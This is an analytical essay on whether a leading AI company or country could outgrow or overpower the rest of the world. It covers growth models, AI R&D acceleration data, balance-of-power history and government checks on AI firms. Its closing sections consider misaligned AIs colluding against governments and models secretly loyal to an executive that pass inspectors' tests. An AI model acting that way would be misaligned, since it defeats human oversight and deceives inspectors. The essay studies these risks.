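Carvalho considers colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for the worst outcome he describes. Colonial history is also a test of whether trade restrains the stronger side, because Europeans often traded with people for decades or centuries before ruling them.

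The East India Company spent its first century and a half in India mainly as a merchant. It fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, lost, and had to pay a fine to get its trading rights back. The empire broke up in the following century. In 1757 the company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Until then it had paid for Indian cloth largely with silver from Europe. Bengal's weavers were no less skilled than before, and the company still wanted their cloth, but it could now pay for it more cheaply with the Indians' own taxes, so it shipped much less silver.

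The people of the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, had something even more valuable to sell, because their islands were the world's only source of nutmeg. They traded with the Dutch but also sold to other merchants, which the Dutch regarded as a breach of contract. In 1621 a Dutch force conquered the islands and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. The Dutch then brought in slaves to tend the trees. The islanders' advantage came from their land, which a conqueror could take and work with other people's labor.

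Trade lasted longer where conquest was difficult. For about four centuries, Europeans in West Africa mostly stayed in coastal forts and often paid rent to African rulers. Tropical diseases killed many of the Europeans who arrived, and African armies could defeat small expeditions. Quinine, steamboats and better guns later made conquest much easier. European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914. Even the long period of trade was peaceful only for some, because much of the trade was in slaves. The gains from that trade went to the buyers and sellers rather than the people sold.

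Dependence on the weaker side's skills could also delay conquest. From 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company relied on Cree and other Indigenous trappers for furs, and for most of the next two centuries it left them in control of most of the land it claimed. In 1870 it transferred its claim to Canada, which wanted the prairies for farmers, who had much less need for trappers than fur traders did.

These cases all ended in foreign rule, so they can't show how often trade leads to conquest. England traded with Portugal for centuries without annexing it. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

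A study by Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other in the past. Jha attributes this to medieval ports, where each group provided services that the other could not easily copy or seize. The people of Banda had no such protection, and Bengal's weavers lost it once the East India Company could tax them.

AI companies have some suppliers they can't easily copy or seize. The most advanced chips come from factories that depend on thousands of engineers, whose know-how is largely unwritten. If someone seized such a factory, it might stop working when the engineers left, so a company that needs the chips has good reason to keep paying for them. If the company's AI learned to build and run chip factories, the company would still want chips but would no longer need the engineers' consent to get them.

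## Whether a leading firm or country could outgrow the rest

A country could end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone if it grew faster than everyone else for long enough. That might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, examined the economics of this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He set aside military force, including whether other countries would use it to stop the leader.

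### Growth that speeds up

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Under superexponential growth, an economy's percentage growth rate rises as it gets larger, so a larger economy grows faster.

Davidson expects this kind of growth once AGI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more chips and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. That loop alone might bring only fast, steady growth. But growth speeds up if the larger workforce also does more research, which makes each chip and robot more productive.

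A simple equation for this is

dY/dt = gY²

where Y is output and g is a constant. The growth rate is gY, so it doubles when output doubles. Dividing both sides by Y² shows that 1/Y falls by g every year, which gives

Y(t) = 1/(1/Y₀ − gt)

where Y₀ is output at the start. Suppose world output starts at 1 and g is 0.1. The table follows two countries that exchange neither goods nor technology.

| Year | Larger country | Its growth rate | Smaller country | Its growth rate | Ratio |
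|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3% | 0.20 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 4.3% | 0.25 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.33 | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 30% | 0.50 | 5% | 6 |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output after 33 years, which is impossible, so it can hold only until something else limits growth.

The smaller country reaches 0.3 after 16.7 years and then follows the same path as the larger one. It stays 16.7 years behind, but the gap in relative size widens as growth speeds up. Over 16.7 years, an economy growing 3% a year becomes 1.6 times as large, while one growing 30% a year becomes about 80 times as large.

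If both countries eventually reached the limits of technology, the larger one would lose its lead, with the smaller one catching up about 17 years after the larger one stopped growing. Davidson thinks a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

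In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell said that growth ten times as fast as today's was more likely than not within about fifty years. But he doubted that adding researchers can speed up progress without limit, because any number of engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. He also saw no sign yet that machines were closing Davidson's loop. That should raise the share of income going to the owners of capital, but Trammell found that the share was still flat. Even in semiconductor manufacturing, about half of the money ultimately pays for labour. These figures might not show an early takeoff, though, if AI transforms software research well before it reaches factories.

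### Why a leader needs half of the world economy

Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. Suppose the country with an output of 0.3 cuts itself off while the others, with a combined output of 0.7, keep trading with each other. After ten years its output is 0.43 and theirs is 2.33, so its share has fallen from 30% to 16%. After 14 years its share is below 2%. If it had kept trading, the whole world would have grown at one rate and its share would still be 30%.

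The result reverses when a country starts with more than half of world output. A country that starts with 60% and cuts itself off from a bloc with the other 40% has 86% of world output after 15 years. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest on its own.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. Davidson finds it plausible that a lead in AI would take it past half, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would have about 70%. But Britain's eightfold rise happened over four centuries, from 1500 to 1900. By Maddison's estimates, its share only tripled between 1700 and 1870, from about 3% to 9%. If American output tripled relative to the rest of the world's,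 the United States would have about half.

A bloc could start much closer to the threshold. Davidson says the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, which is true at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, all the countries that the IMF classes as advanced produce only about 40%. Neither measure is quite right for this purpose, because chips and power plants contribute more to future growth than haircuts.

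Members of a bloc would have to worry that some of them would later outgrow the others, just as people who plan to seize power together have to worry that some of them will later turn on the rest. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that this is less of a risk for a single country because its government can stop a part of it from breaking away.

### Foreign inputs

A leader that stopped trading would lose whatever it couldn't make itself. No country can make advanced chips alone, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Davidson imagines the United States passing half of world output and then suddenly stopping trade, with output everywhere falling to a third of its previous level. Relative sizes would not change, so the United States would still be on course to outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw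 gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better trade terms.

This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2, and the other countries' output fell by only half, from 0.4 to 0.2, the lead would be gone. Even equal losses would take a long time to recover from, because a smaller economy grows more slowly in this model. With g at 0.1, a country whose output dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 would need 33 years to get back to 0.6.

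Davidson expects the loss to be brief because growth would already be very fast. If growth were ten times as fast as in the example, recovery would take a little over three years. A gradual withdrawal would probably cause a smaller loss. Trammell said that in standard models, the long-run gains from trade between similar countries, such as the United States and Canada, are a few percent of GDP, and that the large losses come from breaking up supply chains suddenly.

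### Copying the leader

The growth example assumes that research done in one country does nothing for the other. If each country instead got half the benefit of the other's research, the larger country would at first grow 4% a year and the smaller one 3.5%, rather than 3% and 2%. The difference in growth rates would halve, but the larger country would still pull ahead. If all research spread freely, both would grow 5% and their relative sizes would stay fixed. The smaller country can catch up only if copying is easier than inventing.

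Countries that start behind the leader often grow faster than it does. Japan, South Korea and China each grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technology that others had developed. AI developers copy each other too. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's.

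Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is that others can copy the leader's technology. A company that sells access to its AI lets others train their own models on the AI's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to run the government and the economy.

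A fast-growing leader could also improve its technology faster than others can copy it. If human engineers need two years to reverse-engineer a machine, and the leader's AI replaces the design every month, they will only ever copy obsolete machines. But if those engineers can rent an AI nearly as good as the leader's, they can copy faster too. Much therefore depends on whether the leader sells its best AI abroad.

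### How Britain lost its lead

Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Neither policy worked for long. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. Twenty years later Samuel Slater, who had learned to run such machines as an apprentice, sailed to America having memorized the designs, and by the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island.

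According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23% in 1880 and fell to 14% by 1913. The American share rose from 15% to 32% over the same years. British investors helped finance American growth. By 1914 they had put perhaps a quarter to a third of their country's wealth into foreign assets, including American railway shares and bonds.

Britain's experience supports the objection about copying, but its economy grew only about 2% a year. At that rate, a country twenty years ahead of another has an economy about 1.5 times as large. At 30% a year, its economy would be 190 times as large, so a delay like the one between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill could be decisive.

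### Who owns the growth

A country can lead in AI even if most production happens elsewhere. Davidson expects AI to be most valuable when it directs people and machines, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the factory's owners would keep more of the gain, while a single supplier might eventually buy the factories. Even then, the robots would count towards Germany's output, and Germany could tax them.

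Foreigners can also invest in the leading country. Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych found in *Sovereigns, Upstream Capital Flows* that among developing countries, private money has tended to go where productivity is growing fastest, while lending between governments has tended to go where it is growing more slowly. If private investors followed the same pattern in an AI boom, their money would help the leading country grow, but they would also own part of the result. A country that made 80% of the world's output would receive 60% of the world's income if a quarter of what it earned went to foreign owners. Those owners would still depend on the leader's government to respect their property.

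### One company against the world

A company would have to grow much more than a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. To reach half of world output, the United States would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's, while a company with 0.1% of world output would have to grow about a thousandfold. But a company can own factories in many countries, and a single board can refuse any sale that would help competitors catch up. Davidson thinks it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a company could outgrow the world.

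In his scenario, a company first gets a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor catches up. That capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left. If it can build robots and factories that double its capital every month, it ends up with $512 trillion.

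Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because AI might first improve its own software very quickly and then design factories that grow much faster. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. A company with $250 billion and six months would reach only $16 trillion with monthly doublings, or 4% of the world's capital. To match the rest of the world in those six months, it would have to double its capital every 17 days.

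The company would also need help from firms that know how to make things it can't. ASML, for example, could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer instead.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a short lead could matter much more if AI greatly sped up AI research. In June 2026 she wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. With faster research, the same few months would mean a much larger gap in capability.

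Effective compute offers a rough illustration. If it grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, a developer three months ahead has 1.8 times as much as its competitor. If ten years of such progress happened in one, a three-month lead would mean having about 320 times as much. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human AI researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Her proposed remedies include laws on who may use such models.

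The delay would shrink if competitors could rent the leader's best model for their own research, and grow if the leader kept that model to itself.

So far no developer has kept the lead for long. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's ongoing thread, tracks the lead using an index that combines many AI tests. OpenAI took the lead when its rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic overtook it when its own rate did the same in late 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI in revenue by May 2026. Trammell observed that AI developers have little protection from competitors, because customers quickly switch when someone releases a better model. Anthropic's discounts and price cuts in the third quarter of 2026 suggest the same. The best open-weight models are also only some months behind,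 so a leader that charged too much would lose customers to them.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. At twice the speed, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the earlier pace, which is a real advantage but far too small for a firm to outgrow the rest of the world.

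A leading firm or country could become much larger if AI R&D keeps accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expect the arrival in 2027 of AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

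The blogger who traced the lead from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests that Anthropic may simply have sped up by adopting large-scale training for reasoning, as OpenAI had done earlier. Both companies sped up about twofold, but at different times, and AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's gain. If Anthropic was catching up in this way, a runaway lead is less likely.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's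 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could be doing a lot of that work without speeding up progress if each improvement is also harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements.

OpenAI's data look more dramatic. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

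AI may not be the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. A developer that catches up after a delay will seem to accelerate even if its researchers work no faster than before.

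Two broader measures of capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's latest note. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Loss also does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

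AI is also still weak at some of the judgment that research requires. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose what to work on, faster coding will speed up research less than it speeds up programming.

Developers are also deciding how much to reveal to each other. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI released its loss data, though Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this would show competitors where it stood. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Neither company disclosed how to build its models, so these releases reveal more about the size of the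 lead than about how to close it.

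## Rivals, coalitions and governments that stop a leader

Davidson's growth calculations leave out what other countries would do to stop a leader that was pulling ahead. Several of history's strongest contenders were still expanding when their enemies combined against them. An AI leader might meet the same resistance, but that depends on how reliably and how quickly others unite.

### Balance-of-power theory

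States have no world government to protect them, so each has reason to fear any state strong enough to conquer it. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state comes close to being that strong, the others put their quarrels aside, ally against it, arm themselves and copy whatever made it strong. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) uses the term "balancing" only for actions aimed at the state that might dominate all the rest. Joining the strongest state, for safety or a share of the spoils, is called bandwagoning, and leaving the fighting to others is called buck-passing.

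States are tempted to pass the buck and leave the work of stopping a conqueror to others, because they benefit even if they don't help. Suppose five states would each gain 100 from stopping one, at a total cost of 200. Each would come out ahead by paying an equal share of 40. But if the other four could stop the conqueror alone, the fifth would gain the same 100 and pay nothing. If two or three states hold back for this reason, the conqueror wins.

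### The coalitions against Napoleon

Between 1792 and 1815, France's enemies formed seven coalitions, and France defeated the first five. In the third, formed in 1805, Britain provided money while Austria and Russia provided most of the soldiers. Prussia promised in November to join if its attempt to mediate failed. On 2 December, before Prussia had joined, Napoleon defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. Austria made peace, and Prussia accepted an alliance with France in return for Hanover, which belonged to Britain's king.

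The following autumn Prussia went to war after all, with the Russian army still too far away to help, and lost most of its own army within weeks. In 1807 Russia made peace and became Napoleon's ally, while Prussia gave up more than half its territory. Austria fought Napoleon again in 1809, without either of them, and lost.

In 1812 Napoleon invaded Russia with about 600,000 men, including Austrians and Prussians, and lost most of them. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, and Britain agreed to pay it £666,666 to keep 80,000 men in the field. Austria joined in August. In October the Russians, Austrians, Prussians and Swedes beat Napoleon at Leipzig. The following March, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised 150,000 soldiers and agreed not to make peace separately. Allied troops entered Paris later that month.

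Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, concluded that states did not balance against Napoleon as they later did against the Soviet Union. *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001) disputes this and looks at the wars from 1792 onwards as a whole. Its title describes the events well, since the winning coalition formed eight years after Austerlitz, and only after Napoleon had wrecked his own army in Russia. Had he not invaded, he might have kept his enemies divided for much longer.

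### The alliance against Nazi Germany

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. In September Britain and France let it take the border regions of Czechoslovakia, and in March 1939 it occupied most of the remaining Czech lands. The League of Nations was supposed to organize joint action against aggressors, but War on the Rocks notes that it failed to stop them in the 1930s. After the occupation, Britain promised to defend Poland. Its talks with the Soviet Union failed, partly because Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory.

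In August 1939 Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead. The Soviet Union took eastern Poland and sold Germany oil and grain. After France fell in June 1940, Britain and its empire fought Germany almost alone for a year. Soviet supplies were still reaching Germany when it invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. The United States was sending weapons to Britain and later to the Soviets, but it entered the war only in December 1941, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Germany declared war on the United States four days after the attack.

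*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* calls the American and Soviet alliance in World War II the best example of rivals uniting against a common enemy. The alliance does show that even bitter rivals can fight on the same side, but the two countries entered the war because the Axis powers invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, not because they had noticed the threat in time and agreed to act. A company that expanded by selling useful products would not force its rivals to act in this way.

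### Balancing outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues collected eight studies of other times and places, from Assyria in about 900 BC to East Asia in about 1900. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents this research, in which case after case ended in hegemony. Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons besides buck-passing why balancing may fail. States are often unsure who the main threat is, aspiring hegemons can buy off some of their opponents, and powerful people inside a threatened state may resist the reforms it needs.

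Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* examines why other states managed to check Wei and Qi but not Qin. In the fourth century BC, the state of Qi twice rescued a neighbour from Wei by attacking Wei itself. In 284 BC a coalition that included Qin overran most of Qi, which had been one of the few states strong enough to oppose Qin. AI companies that united against the current leader could make the same mistake if most of the benefit went to the second-placed company.

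States also respond to what a leader seems to want. Jack Levy and William Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) found that over the last five centuries, states often allied against the leading land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. The more concentrated naval power was, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against the leading sea power became. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), found that even on land, states combined against a leader only when it came close to dominating Europe.

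An AI company that sells to everyone is more like a trading sea power than like Napoleon, so this evidence suggests it would have more partners than enemies. Threats can change that. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, wrote that nobody should be surprised by the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarizes a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. The evidence may be consistent with a weaker version, in which states care about relative power and often resist a leader but don't necessarily succeed.

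Even Europe's record may be a poor guide to a contest for the whole world. Kaufman and colleagues describe the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that Europe stayed divided because new powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering the contest. In a worldwide contest, there would be no outside powers left to enter.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, cited both conquests in reply to a critic who thought AI projects were too small to take over the world. The critic had pointed out that a project spending $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would need some 17 doublings to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had started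 with less than that share of Mexico's income and population.

Both conquerors relied on more than their own soldiers. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, while smallpox killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. The coalition in Mexico defeated the dominant power, the Aztecs, but the Spaniards ended up ruling their own allies as well. An AI company could gain power similarly by making itself indispensable to one side in someone else's rivalry, such as the one between the United States and China.

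### How governments curbed two companies

A company also has to deal with the government of its home country. The East India Company had a large army in India, but it owed its legal existence to a charter from London. In 1772 it ran short of cash and asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, and in 1773 passed a law that appointed a governor-general and council to oversee the company's Indian territories. The company could still fight back, and ten years later it helped defeat a bill that would have put commissioners chosen by Parliament in charge.

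In 1784 Parliament gave a board of ministers control over the company's political decisions. Parliament renewed the charter every twenty years, and used the renewals to end the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army, but Indians gained no more say in their government. Curbing the company had taken 85 years, during which it conquered most of India.

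Standard Oil's case was faster. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, and two years later Ohio's supreme court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the Standard Oil trust. The owners regrouped under New Jersey's more permissive laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered a break-up that produced 34 companies. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and grew richer as the share prices rose.

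That lawsuit lasted about five years, long enough for a company that doubles in size every year to become 32 times as large. Anthropic's quarterly revenue recently grew about twelvefold in one year, although it is unlikely to keep growing that fast for five years.

### Escape velocity

The essay on the August dispute treats dominance as a race between the leader and everyone else. It compares the leader's power and how fast that power is growing with the others' combined power and how readily they would unite. A leader reaches "escape velocity" if it becomes too strong to stop before the others can recognize the threat, agree on a response and act.

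Suppose a company has 5% of all power, by some measure, and the others can stop it until it has half. To reach half, its power must grow 19-fold relative to theirs, which takes a little over four doublings. The others have more than four years if it doubles every year, but only about 13 months if it doubles every three months. A coalition that needs a year each to notice, agree and act would succeed in the first case and fail in the second.

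AI could help rivals and governments respond faster too. It could analyse the leader's purchases or draft a treaty in an afternoon. But legislators would still have to vote and courts to hear both sides, so the slowest steps might not speed up much.

The essay cites Anthropic's growth as an early sign of this race, reporting that its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. It describes a price war begun by Meta and an alliance of large AI companies supporting open-weight models as first attempts to fight back. The price war is weak evidence, because companies often undercut each other without fearing that one of them will take over. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic's opponents are still stronger if they act together. It recommends tracking companies by revenue growth and countries by their share of AI computing power. Revenue growth alone could mislead,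 because a fast-growing company that rents its computers still depends on their owners.

Speed may also affect who the hegemon would be. According to the essay, a fast transition would probably favour the United States, while one lasting decades would probably give China and middle-sized powers time to unite. One reader commented that a fast transition would more likely favour the developer than its government, if humans kept control at all. The response to this comment was that speed does help companies, but that if Anthropic and OpenAI remained nearly tied, the most likely hegemon would be parts of the US government together with a few groups of developers.

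### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft takeoff", meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought it plausible that a thirty-year technological lead during the industrial era would have let a country conquer the world. At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead might be enough, and at 100 times, about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

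He later found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leading project has 90 secret discoveries and each project makes 30 new discoveries a year, so the lead is three years. If public research then raises both projects' pace to 300 a year, 90 secrets give a lead of only about four months. The leader still has only 90 secrets, not the 900 that a thirty-year lead meant at the old pace.

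If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the three-year lead doesn't shrink, as with the two growing countries that exchanged no technology. By the time the pace has risen tenfold, the leader has 900 secrets. An advantage therefore depends on how much of a project's progress comes from its own research. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that widely shared progress works strongly against a decisive advantage. But he still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research when the takeoff began would probably have a large enough lead to gain one.

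Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had objected that a project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up sales, so it can afford fewer chips and less of other people's technology. He argued that if its technology were good enough to take over the world, it could grow faster by selling products. But he found it plausible that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

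Kokotajlo answered that a government could avoid the problem of lost sales by taxing a booming economy and spending the money on a secret project. He also thought a company wouldn't have to fight the US government, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying and activism aided by advanced AI. The first reply is a good reason to worry about states. The second is harder to judge, because nobody has shown how much AI would improve lobbying when the other side also has it.

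Theft could shrink a secret lead. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated their systems already. He has since proposed that rivals deliberately share much more. *AI 2040*, a plan he discussed with Lawfare, would have the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race.

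Transparency would help a coalition notice a leader in time, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that countries that can see they are losing the race may attack before the leader becomes unbeatable. Transparency would be safer with agreed limits on the leader, so that a country falling behind had some choice other than war or surrender.

### Levers over a leading AI company

Restricting access to chips is probably the strongest way to stop a leader in AI for now. A few companies design the chips that run advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Cutting off a company's supply would slow its growth, but the chips it already owned would keep working. A company that rents computing power is easier to stop, and Anthropic rents much of its capacity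 from Google and Amazon, which also sell their own AI.

Local officials and utilities also have some leverage, because a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city and usually needs permits and a grid connection. However, some developers have begun to install their own gas generators, and a company can also build in a country with fewer requirements.

Investors can refuse to fund a company that is spending more than it earns, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, but they lose that power once its profits can pay for its growth. A general loss of confidence could even help the leader. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in railroad history could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

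Antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, but in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Regulators can block a merger more quickly, which would help against a leader that grows by buying competitors, but not against one that grows by running more copies of its own AI.

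Governments are also customers, and in 2026 the US government used that position against Anthropic. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended much of the government's action while the case continued.

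The essay on escape velocity treats these disputes as an attempt to reassert the state's power over AI companies, and Anthropic's ability to prevail as a sign that its technology had become indispensable. But Anthropic needed a court order to protect it from the government, so it still depended on the state's institutions. The government also had an alternative, because OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Without a close competitor, Anthropic could have bargained much harder.

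A government's most drastic option is nationalization. President Wilson took control of the railroads in 1917, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalization, the executive branch could control which models developers release and what values they train into them. This would stop the company, but it would also give its AI to a government that already has an army and the power to tax.

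### Cotra's two proposals

These levers work only while the government can do without the company. Cotra expects doing without it to become harder as police and armies come to need AI to protect people from other AI, for example to find software flaws or stop hostile drones. If one company's AI were far ahead, other systems might be unable to check it. If that AI were also secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would be relying on a system that would side with the executive against it.

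One response would be to keep several companies level with each other. Cotra points out that a close race leaves them less time to make their AI safe, and that nobody could control the race precisely. Having several companies also might not be enough. She worries that if the American and Chinese militaries both relied on misaligned AIs, those AIs might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed.

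Her first proposal is to require AI companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. Rivals could then do research with the leader's best model, and the public would know what that model could do. But if the leader kept 90% of its chips for itself, it could still run nine times as many copies as all its customers combined. The rule might also let criminals use a model that was good at breaking into computers as soon as the leader did.

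The second proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to prevent the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. This would make it harder for a company to use its AI to seize power, but it would do less against a government that could change the law first. Both rules would need outside inspectors, and the second would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can test whether a model is for sale by trying to buy it, but a model with a hidden loyalty might behave perfectly whenever they tested it.
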